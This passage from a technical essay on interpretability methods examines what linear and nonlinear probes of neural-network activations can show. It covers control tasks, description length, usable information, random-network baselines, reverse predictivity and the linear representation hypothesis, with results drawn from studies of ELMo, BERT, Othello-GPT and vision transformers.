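The first step of the dictum, that the activity carries information, is sound but establishes little. The reason is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let T be the target variable, S the network's input and R the activations at some layer. The network computes R from S alone, so R tells nothing more about T to someone who already knows S. In symbols, I(T; R | S) = 0. The information that S and R jointly carry about T splits up in two ways:

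I(T; S, R) = I(T; S) + I(T; R | S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R)

The term I(T; R | S) is zero and I(T; S | R) cannot be negative, so

I(T; S) = I(T; R) + I(T; S | R) ≥ I(T; R)

A layer can therefore contain no more information about the target than the input does, and no more than the layer before it.

Suppose a probe reads the target from layer 10 with 95% accuracy. Attaching that probe to a copy of the network's first ten layers creates a probe on the raw input that also scores 95%. So if there is no limit on what a probe may compute, the best probe on the input does at least as well as the best probe on any layer, and a high score cannot show that the network has computed anything. The same problem arises in decoding from the retina. Pohl and colleagues note that sophisticated models can already decode an object's category from early visual areas. Responses in later areas vary more specifically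 with the category and less with things such as the object's orientation.

The data processing inequality applies to whole layers, but researchers who study transformers usually probe a single token position, and attention can bring information there from other positions. Even an unrestricted probe can therefore do better at the same position from one layer to the next, and this improvement shows that the network has moved information to that position.

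### Control tasks

Since a powerful probe can do the network's work, researchers have tried to measure how much of a score comes from the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did so for ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. No rule of grammar connects a word with its random tag, so the probe has to memorise the pairs. They then defined

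selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise. With 10 hidden units, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real tags, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

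Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word itself, which is easier from that layer.

The method has a weakness, because the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. A probe has to recognise a word before it can supply its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that prompts the language model to give the tags. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points lower than on the real ones. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. High selectivity shows that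 a probe does much better at the real task than at memorising one arbitrary label per word. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

A control task is most useful when it tests for the specific shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other relationship between the states and their labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one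 model and 0.263 for the other.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes a probe to reach its score. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she must send for Bob to recover the labels. A good probe shortens the message, because Alice can use short codes for labels that the probe predicts confidently. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the bits needed to convey it also count toward the message's length.

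One way to pay is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any model. Both of them train the same probe on it, use that probe to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly and produces a long message. The alternative is to charge for the probe's weights directly:

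L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights agreed in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E averages over weights drawn from β. KL measures how much β differs from α. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The second code gave these lengths, in thousands of bits.

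| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because the vectors there, like the random tags, depend only on the word, while a real tag can also depend on the sentence. But the message for the random tags is over 50% longer than the one for the real tags. Training with the second code also prunes unneeded units from the probe. At layer 0 the two hidden layers kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Accuracy at layer 0 ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten versions of the probe, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

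Unlike selectivity, description length does not require a search for a probe of the right size, which is a practical advantage. But it still measures how easily a probe learns the labels. A later layer of the network has different weights and a different training history, so information that is easy for the probe to extract may not be easy for that layer to use.

### Whether to restrict the probe at all

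Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. On their view, probing is an attempt to estimate mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can calculate H(T | R), the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, because this requires the true probabilities. A probe q supplies an estimate, its average value of −log q(t | r) on fresh data. This is its cross-entropy, H_q(T | R), and it exceeds the true value by the KL divergence between the true probabilities and those of the probe. The divergence is never negative, so

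I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information that the activations contain about the tags. A better probe gives a tighter bound, and restricting the probe can only loosen it. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe cannot learn to predict the tags from activations that contain no information about them.

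To put the estimate in context, they subtract the information that survives when a function c discards part of the activations:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In their experiments, c keeps only the identity of the word, so the gain measures what BERT's sensitivity to context adds. For parts of speech, they found a positive gain in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, they found a gain in every language, but it was at most 12%. These figures are differences between two lower bounds, so they can be too high or too low. Pohl and colleagues warn more generally that a decoder may find more information about one variable than another only because it fits the second one badly.

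Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives exactly the same vector to two words in different contexts, which is plausible for vectors of real numbers. Each vector then determines the whole sentence, and so holds exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. The mathematics is correct, but it makes mutual information a poor measure of what a network has learned, because an untrained network that gives every word in context its own vector would get the same value. Pimentel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

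Xu and colleagues had proposed one a few weeks earlier in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They choose a class V of permitted readers and define

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any reader in V can reach with the activations, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without them. An encrypted message about an opponent's plans has high mutual information with the plans, but no usable information for readers who can't break the code. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. Under certain restrictions on V, it becomes R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

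Processing can increase usable information, so measuring it avoids the problem of decoding from the retina. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a text makes more of its information usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear code may hold plenty of information but little that is usable.

Suppose that Othello-GPT's activations contain a disc's owner and the player to move as two separate directions, and that all four combinations are equally common. The disc's colour then has one bit of entropy. The two directions together determine the colour, so the mutual information between the activations and colour is also one bit. The best linear probe gives each colour a probability of one half, which leaves the full bit of uncertainty. The usable information about colour is therefore zero for linear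 probes and one bit for two-layer probes, while the usable information about ownership is one bit for both.

Once the definition specifies the class of readers, much of the disagreement about restricting probes turns out to concern different questions. Pohl and colleagues say a decoder should be as flexible as the data allow when it is used to measure a statistical relation, but limited to what a downstream neuron or layer can do when it is used to model how the brain reads its own activity. Ivanova and colleagues likewise hold that the research goal should determine the choice of probe. Pimentel and colleagues are right about claims that information is present, but a claim about what a system can readily use needs a restricted probe and some reason to think the restriction fits the system.

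That reason is often hard to find, and one response is to report results for many restrictions at once. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) scores a representation by the whole trade-off between a probe's complexity and its accuracy. The paper concludes that labelling parts of speech is too simple a task to evaluate how much linguistic structure a representation encodes. Predicting the full grammatical tree of a sentence revealed a wide gap between vectors that depend on context and vectors that don't.

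### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, with instructions to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity significantly predicted what the photographs showed. The analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some reached significance by chance.

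*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for similar errors in research on neural networks. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with entirely random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several components of the averages correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with better than trivial accuracy.

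A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success probably isn't a statistical accident. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so averaging them over a sentence preserves traces of which words it contains, and words such as "awful" predict sentiment. The probe therefore detects real information, but that information comes from the input rather than from training. Random features also often permit linear readout, which complicates claims about format.

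The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any number of random copies, B. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, which is just low enough to meet the usual 0.05 threshold. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks with 100 random copies each.

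| Target | Network | Compared with guessing or the commonest label | Compared with random copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Large effects at every layer | No layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers remain above, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | R² of about 0.45 from the word embeddings alone | Later layers clearly above |

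For the places, the random copies kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. These random layers lowered R² from about 0.45 to 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers slightly improved on the random baseline. By the last layers, the trained network's R² was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random copies. Training these layers clearly had an effect, though much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

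The sentiment probes had only 1,000 sentences to train and test on, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, though it never reached significance. Failing this test doesn't show that a network lacks the information, or even that training added none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech, noting that the outer layers contain plenty of information about them but that a network with random layers also preserves much of it.

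Accuracy may also be the wrong score to compare. On part-of-speech tags, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% on an untrained version of ELMo and 96.6% on the second trained layer, so training appears to have had almost no effect. But selectivity rose from 20.6 to 31.4. Voita and Titov found the same pattern with description length. On a larger set of sentences, accuracy was only slightly higher on a trained first layer than on a random one (97.8% versus 95.7%), but the description length under the block-by-block code fell from 294,000 bits to 192,000. In both cases, training seems to have made the tags easier to extract without making them much more predictable.

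A baseline with shuffled labels tests whether activations and labels are related at all. One with fully random weights tests whether training contributed to the probe's success, and one with random layers above trained embeddings tests whether training those layers contributed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests rotating the activations at random, but this is of little use with an ordinary linear probe because its weights can rotate to match. None of these baselines can identify a unique explanation of what the network computes, a problem that also affects causal methods. The paper presents this as a deeper problem than false positives.

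### New measurements, new items and new domains

A probe's score supports claims about inputs like those in its test set. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish several levels of generalisation. At the lowest, the test set contains new measurements of the same items that the decoder was trained on. This is enough when the claim covers only those items, as in a study of how the motor cortex represents the five fingers, but not when the claim is about cats and dogs in general. Using more pictures doesn't help if the test reuses the training pictures, because a linear decoder has a weight for every voxel or neuron and can fit the peculiarities of a large set.

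Repeating a measurement on the same input adds almost nothing for an artificial network, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same activations each time. The test items have to be new, and what counts as new depends on the claim. In a part-of-speech experiment, the test sentences are new, but most of their words also occur in the training sentences. This is why a probe can do well on Hewitt and Liang's control task. They note that the share of test words that also occurred in training limits the probe's score, because it can only guess on the rest. A researcher could remove the advantage of memorising by testing only on words that don't occur in the training sentences. If the probe still recognised nouns, it would have to be using something that nouns share.

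A probe supports a broader claim if it also succeeds in a domain it wasn't trained on. Neuroscientists have trained decoders on what people see and tested them on what people imagine, to find out whether the brain uses a similar code for both. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also suggest training on photographs of cats and dogs and testing on artificial images that contain only some of the distinguishing features, such as the shape of the ears, which would help to show which features the code relies on. Nanda did a similar test with his colour probe for Othello-GPT. When he moved it from black's turns to white's, its answers reversed, which revealed that it was reading ownership rather than colour. A random split of all the positions would not have revealed this.

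A probe fitted to one trained network supports a claim only about that network. Similarly, Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder fitted to one person's brain and tested on new pictures may support a claim about pictures in general, but not about people in general. The evidence that Othello networks of this kind encode ownership linearly is better than usual in this respect, because Hazineh and colleagues trained their own network and found the same result.

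## When a linear probe is evidence of a linear representation

Researchers who report a successful linear probe often say that the network "linearly represents" the target variable. They may mean that a weighted sum of the activations recovers the variable. They may mean that the activations move in a consistent direction as the variable changes, even on new kinds of input. Or they may mean that the variable accounts for much of the variation in the activations. A good score on held-out data supports only the first of these claims.

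Two activations are enough to separate these claims. Let z be the target variable, with variance 1, and let n be an unrelated quantity with variance 10. Suppose that

a₁ = z + n

a₂ = n

Since a₁ − a₂ equals z, a linear probe gets a perfect score. The probe's weights are (1, −1), but raising z moves the activations along (1, 0). z contributes only about 5% of the total variance, which is 11 + 10 = 21. The probe would also fail on inputs where the two activations don't contain the same n. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn of the same effect in brain data, where a decoder can put a large weight on a voxel that contains only noise because subtracting it cancels noise in another voxel.

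*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) describes the general form of the mismatch between a probe's weights and the direction of change. Rewriting every activation vector h as Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, turns a direction of change v into Av, but the probe's weights w have to become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w) to give the same scores. Probe weights and directions of change are lists of numbers of the same length, so researchers routinely compare them or add probe weights to activations as if the weights were directions of change.

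### Explicit information and its readers

Neuroscientists care about weighted sums because a single downstream neuron could compute one if it received input from enough of the population. Information that a neuron could read out this way is explicit. Kriegeskorte and Douglas would also call information explicit if a neuron could read it out in some simple nonlinear ways, such as by responding to activity patterns near a preferred pattern.

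Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, object that linearity is a fairly arbitrary criterion. Real neurons tend to take few inputs and combine them nonlinearly, whereas a linear decoder combines signals from every neuron or voxel it is given. When the recordings cover the whole brain, no region receives all the signals that the decoder combines.

Transformers raise the same issue, because an MLP applies a nonlinear function straight after its weighted sums. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. At layer 14, the size of each number varies along its own direction, and a straight line through the plane of these two directions separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is. A linear probe on this plane would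 correctly show that the answer is easy to read out, but it would give the wrong idea of how the network computes it. Some neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers only within limited ranges, others detect the ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine their outputs into a comparison that works across the ranges.

### Linear readout from random features

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, define a much stronger property than linear readability. A network's activations f(x) form a "linear world model" of a set of variables z if

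f(x) = W z̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

Here z̃ is z rescaled so that its components are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, μ is a constant, and ε is everything else in the activations, which must be uncorrelated with z̃. The size of ε is limited by

E‖ε‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the variance that the variables contribute. So σ² caps the ratio of other variance to variance from z. In the example with two activations it would have to be at least 20, while a strict linear world model needs a value near zero.

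They contrast this with a network that merely computes a great many nonlinear functions of its input, some combination of which happens to give z. Their first proposition, which follows from older work on random features, states that such a combination exists even in a random network if the network is wide enough. The proof works like an opinion poll. Suppose that the target is a weighted average over a large family of functions ψ:

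z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(x; ω)]

where ω picks out one function and β(ω) is its weight. A random network with d features has in effect drawn d of these functions at random, so the corresponding average over its own features estimates z. If no function exceeds K in size and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. For k variables, a linear readout with total squared error below e then exists with probability at least 1 − δ once

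d ≥ kK²R² / (eδ)

R measures how hard the target is to build from these functions, and it is small for smooth targets. The formula implies that width can replace learning, but we have to measure whether networks of ordinary width are wide enough.

### Reverse predictivity and its companions

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. The main one, reverse predictivity, fits an encoding probe by linear regression and asks how much of the total variance in the activations it explains:

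R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − W_rev z − μ‖² / E‖f − E f‖²

W_rev and μ are the weights and constant that give the best prediction. A linear world model has a reverse R² of at least 1/(1 + σ²). The example with two activations has a forward R² of 1 and a reverse R² of 1/21.

The maximum possible reverse R² differs between networks. If r of the variables are linearly independent, they can linearly explain variation in at most r dimensions. Reverse R² therefore cannot exceed the share of activation variance in the first r principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most. For two independent variables, the maximum is the share in the first two components. Dividing reverse R² by this maximum makes networks easier to compare.

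Spectral concentration measures how well those leading components can be predicted as linear functions of the variables. It rescales the first r components to equal variance, predicts each from z, and averages the shares of variance explained. The remaining test is to train an ordinary probe in one condition and test it in another, such as a different drawing style. This gives evidence about whether the direction generalises.

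Each test checks a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model, so a low score is evidence against such a model.

### A simulation with known variables

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two variables uniformly from a square, applied 256 random cosine functions to them, and fed the results to a two-layer ReLU network. They either left the network's weights random or trained it to output the two variables through a linear readout. Some training runs used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

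A random network about 100 units wide already had a forward R² near 1, as the proposition predicts. The reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. At a width of 1,024, the trained networks had these scores.

| Training | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 |
| Without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 |

The readout needs large weights to recover a variable from a direction in which the activations barely vary, so weight decay favours networks whose activations vary substantially along the directions that encode the variables. In the network trained with weight decay, two principal components accounted for 99.57% of the variance. Both trained networks solved the task perfectly, so the difference in reverse R² reflects how they were trained rather than how much information they carry about the variables.

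In theory, the random network's reverse R² should approach zero, but it is 0.2. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the finite network not meeting the theory's assumptions. The input may be a simpler explanation. The two variables already account linearly for 24.5% of the variance of the cosines, and the random network probably preserves much of this linear relationship.

Spectral concentration was a weaker test. In random networks it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024, so in wide networks it only partly separates random weights from trained ones.

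### Pretrained vision models

To study real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals whose positions give 12 variables. A program draws the same kinds of layout in two styles, underwater and western. The team tested six pretrained vision transformers, which process images as patches, and compared each with a randomly initialised copy. In each cell below, the pretrained network's score comes first.

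| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation in the other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
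| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

At these widths, training clearly improves linear readability, so the random-feature result does not fully explain the probes' success. But the size of the improvement depends on how the penalty on the probe's weights is set. The random copy of the base DINOv3 model scored 0.33 with a fixed penalty and 0.66 when cross-validation chose the penalty, while the pretrained model's score hardly changed.

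None of the pretrained networks is close to being a linear world model of the positions. The tests also rank the networks differently than the probes do. The large DINOv3 model has a higher forward R² than the small one but a lower reverse R² (0.169 versus 0.257). A larger model probably represents more things besides position, so position would make up a smaller share of its representation even if the model encodes it better.

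Kutluozen and colleagues regard transfer between styles as the strongest sign of learned structure. DINOv3 shows this transfer, with a correlation between predicted and true positions of about 0.5 in the new style, compared with at most 0.10 for the random copies. But CLIP's random copy transfers nearly as well as the trained model. Even for DINOv3, the probe's output needs recalibrating, because its R² in the new style is otherwise −58.8. After they rescaled the output using half of the new-style images, R² was 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

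Pretraining organises these features around position far more than random weights do, but the raw pixels do about as well when reverse R² is measured as a share of its ceiling. With the images shrunk to 32 by 32, the pixels' reverse R² is 0.166, or 0.42 of its ceiling, a larger share than any network in the table reaches. A linear probe on the same pixels has a forward R² of 0.995, also higher than for any of the six networks.

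The result can reverse on simpler images. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of images that each show one object in a plain room, the base DINOv3 model and its random copy both have a forward R² of 0.96, but the random copy has a reverse R² of 0.67 and the pretrained model has 0.11. Object size and colour account for most of the variation in these images, so a random network that stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything. The result also depends on how the researcher encodes the variables. When Kutluozen and colleagues coded each cyclic variable, such as hue, as a single number instead of a sine and cosine, the pretrained model scored slightly higher than the random copy.

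### Low-variance and curved codes

A network can depend on a direction that explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two yes-or-no properties of its input, one a linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. The network made no errors on new data, and its last layer computed both answers from weighted sums of the preceding activations. In those activations, the linear property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one about 5%. Reverse predictivity would make the nonlinear property look minor, although reporting it is half of the network's task.

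Part of the gap arises because features that a network learns first tend to get more variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, also found that how common a feature is in the data has an effect. A feature's share of variance therefore depends partly on training history. Lampinen and colleagues point out that neuroscientists often use this share to measure a signal's importance.

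Curved codes cause a different error. Suppose that a network encodes an angle θ, such as a hue, perfectly as a point on a circle:

f = (cos θ, sin θ)

If θ is spread evenly from −π to π and the researcher labels each input with θ, the best linear probe has a forward R² of 6/π², or about 0.61, because no weighted sum of the coordinates can jump from π back to −π. The reverse R² is 3/π², or about 0.30. If the labels are cos θ and sin θ instead, both scores are 1. The representation is the same in both cases and has no noise. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and claim only that low scores rule out a linear world model of the variables as specified.

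The tests built on variance also depend on the coordinates. Replace the two activations from the beginning of this section with

b₁ = 100(a₁ − a₂) = 100z

b₂ = a₂ = n

This change is linear and reversible, so a later layer with adjusted weights could compute exactly what it did before. But the change raises z's share of the variance from 5% to 99.9%. Yao and colleagues note that rotations and uniform rescaling preserve principal components and related measures, but general linear changes do not. Reverse R² behaves the same way.

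How much this matters depends on where the researcher reads the activations. Standard attention compares query and key vectors only through their dot products. A matching change to the keys can therefore cancel any invertible linear change to the queries, so the variances of queries and keys are little guide to what the network computes. These changes leave the residual stream untouched. Scale also affects training, as the effect of weight decay showed, so variance can still provide evidence about how a particular network learned.

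### Choosing nonlinear probes by symmetry

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, use this freedom of coordinates to decide which probes a researcher should allow. They imagine two language models that give identical scores to every possible next token. Each model computes the scores from its last activations with a linear map. If both maps have full rank and the activations fill their space, one model's last activations must be an invertible linear function of the other's. Allowing a bias in the readout adds a constant shift, which makes the relation affine:

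h′ = Ah + b

The same kind of probe should then be able to detect the same properties in both models. So if a family of probes contains a function p(h), it should also contain p(Ah + b) for every invertible matrix A and every vector b.

Lee and Kondor also want probes to be simple, which they define as belonging to a finite-dimensional linear space, where every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that, apart from the trivial family containing only zero, the only families that meet both conditions are those consisting of all polynomials up to some chosen degree. Substituting Ah + b into a quadratic gives another quadratic, so the quadratic family is closed. ReLU fails because its kink can be moved to infinitely many places, and weighted sums of a finite list of functions can't produce all the results. Linear probes with a bias are the degree-one case, and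 quadratic probes are the degree-two case.

Linear probes failed to recover disc colour in Othello-GPT because colour depended on the product of two binary variables, which has degree two. Lee and Kondor embedded two such variables in 64 dimensions and trained probes to predict whether they were equal. A linear probe was 50.1% accurate and a quadratic probe 100%. Their probe restricted to 50 chosen products of coordinates failed after a change of coordinates (R² of −18.3), because a pattern that is sparse in one set of coordinates usually isn't sparse in another.

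A full quadratic probe has too many weights for most datasets, so they recommend a version that multiplies just two weighted sums and adds a linear term. They tried it on subject-verb number agreement in Pythia-410m, a small language model, using scores from linear probes on the two words.

| Probe on the two words' scores | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.755 |
| Full quadratic | 0.872 |
| One product of two weighted sums | 0.955 |

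The subject and verb in each pair came from different sentences, which removed a possible shortcut but also meant that the network never processed the two words together. The result shows that each word's grammatical number is readable and that multiplication recovers agreement, but not that the network itself represents agreement.

The symmetry argument gives a principled reason to try quadratic probes when a linear one fails, but a weaker reason to reject other nonlinear probes. A two-layer ReLU probe with biases and a fixed width also keeps its form when the coordinates change, because its first layer can absorb A and b. Lee and Kondor's definition of simplicity excludes it because adding two such probes can require a wider one. Their own single-product probes aren't closed under addition either, although they lie inside the quadratic family. The exact result applies only to the last layer,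 and Lee and Kondor expect that middle layers may have other symmetries.

### Where the linear representation hypothesis stands

The linear representation hypothesis is now cited much more often than it is tested. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear methods. The strong version holds that networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, and the weak version holds that they represent some features this way.

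The strong version is false if a feature has to occupy a single direction. The survey lists circular codes for days of the week and months of the year, spiral codes for numbers and the periodic table, and a recurrent network that stores the position of a token in concentric layers. The weak version has plenty of support, including linear representations of sentiment, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. But it is nearly impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are represented linearly, and finding one that isn't doesn't contradict that.

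Researchers also only partly understand why linear methods succeed in some cases and not others. Mathematical arguments for linear codes apply to the last layer, where the network computes its predictions, whereas experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. In two language models, a linear map could take a country to its capital but not a company to its chief executive. Such maps tended to work for pairs that often occur together in the training data.

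The survey proposes replacing the general hypothesis with claims about one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. A feature is linearly represented in that layer if some linear probe predicts it on those inputs with an average error below a stated tolerance. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim. This makes the hypothesis testable, but it still defines representation only as linear readability. A wide enough random network would meet that definition for any smooth feature, so the definition also needs a baseline.

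Even the circular codes count against the hypothesis only on some readings of it. Yao and colleagues note that a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. A circle lies in a plane, and a network could add that plane's contribution to others just as it adds single directions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) includes this idea in its "weak hypothesis", in which activations combine single directions with curved pieces of higher dimension. The survey's weak version is a different claim.

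Finding a circle does not show that the network calculates with it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and presents evidence that the models use them. GPT-2 has such circles too, but can hardly answer the questions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents months in a circle where they appear in the text, but then works out "six months after August" with the same base-10 addition neurons it uses for ordinary numbers. Hindupur and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Qwen. Its representations of numbers are curved, but edits along a single straight direction were enough to change its comparisons.

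## What a failed or partly successful probe shows

When a probe fails, researchers sometimes conclude that the information isn't there. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* gives an example from the parahippocampal place area, a brain region that responds to scenes. Kravitz, Peng and Baker could decode a scene's spatial layout from fMRI activity in this region but not its semantic content, and argued that the region represents only the layout. But if just a few neurons responded to each kind of scene, the region could represent semantic content without fMRI detecting it.

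### From failure to absence

The reasoning goes as follows.

1. If the activations contained the information, this probe would have succeeded.
2. The probe did not succeed.
3. So the activations do not contain the information.

The argument is valid, but a low score supports only the second premise. The first premise, about what would have happened if the information had been there, needs separate evidence. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder scores lower on independent data when its assumptions are wrong, so researchers who make such mistakes are more likely to conclude that there is no information. This makes decoding a safe test of whether information is present, but almost any flaw in the design can make it look absent.

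Taken literally, the conclusion that the information is absent is also nearly always false for an artificial network, because a probe with no limits could recover almost anything about the input. A useful claim of absence has to be about what a limited class of probes cannot extract.

How much a failure should change anyone's mind depends on the test's power, which is the probability that the probe passes if the information is there. If α is the probability that it passes when the information is absent, then

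P(failure | absent) / P(failure | present) = (1 − α) / (1 − power)

With α at 5% and power at 80%, a probe is 4.75 times as likely to fail if the information is absent as if it is present. With power at 20%, it is only 1.2 times as likely, so a failure is hardly evidence of absence. Power here depends on every choice in the probe hypothesis, as well as on the number of test items.

### Ways to miss information that is there

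| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Relabel the same activations under another definition, and verify a sample of the labels |
| Too narrow a class of mappings | Refit with a more flexible probe and enough data to train it |
| Wrong layer or position | Scan other layers and positions, using a separate control variable to choose among them |
| Too little data | Plot the score against the size of the training set |
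| Unsuitable inputs | Confirm that the target varies across the inputs and that the network can do the task |

A probe's result can change because a label is defined wrongly, as with Othello-GPT, or because it is applied carelessly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had language models write conclusions from premises and used probes on their activations to predict whether each conclusion would be correct. A keyword-matching rule labelled 15.7% of the conclusions correct, while two AI judges applying a strict standard accepted only 5.5%. With the keyword labels, the probe did about as well as a baseline that used ten visible features of the text, but with the judges' labels it did clearly worse.

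*Refit the Probe* (2026) checks whether a linear probe scored low because it was restricted to linear mappings. At two layers of a transformer, the linear probe scored 0.560 and 0.572, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525 and 0.517, so the restriction doesn't seem to explain the low scores. But a probe with a hidden layer can closely imitate a linear one, so its lower scores must come from how it was fitted. The check therefore covers only the nonlinear mappings that this probe could learn from the available data.

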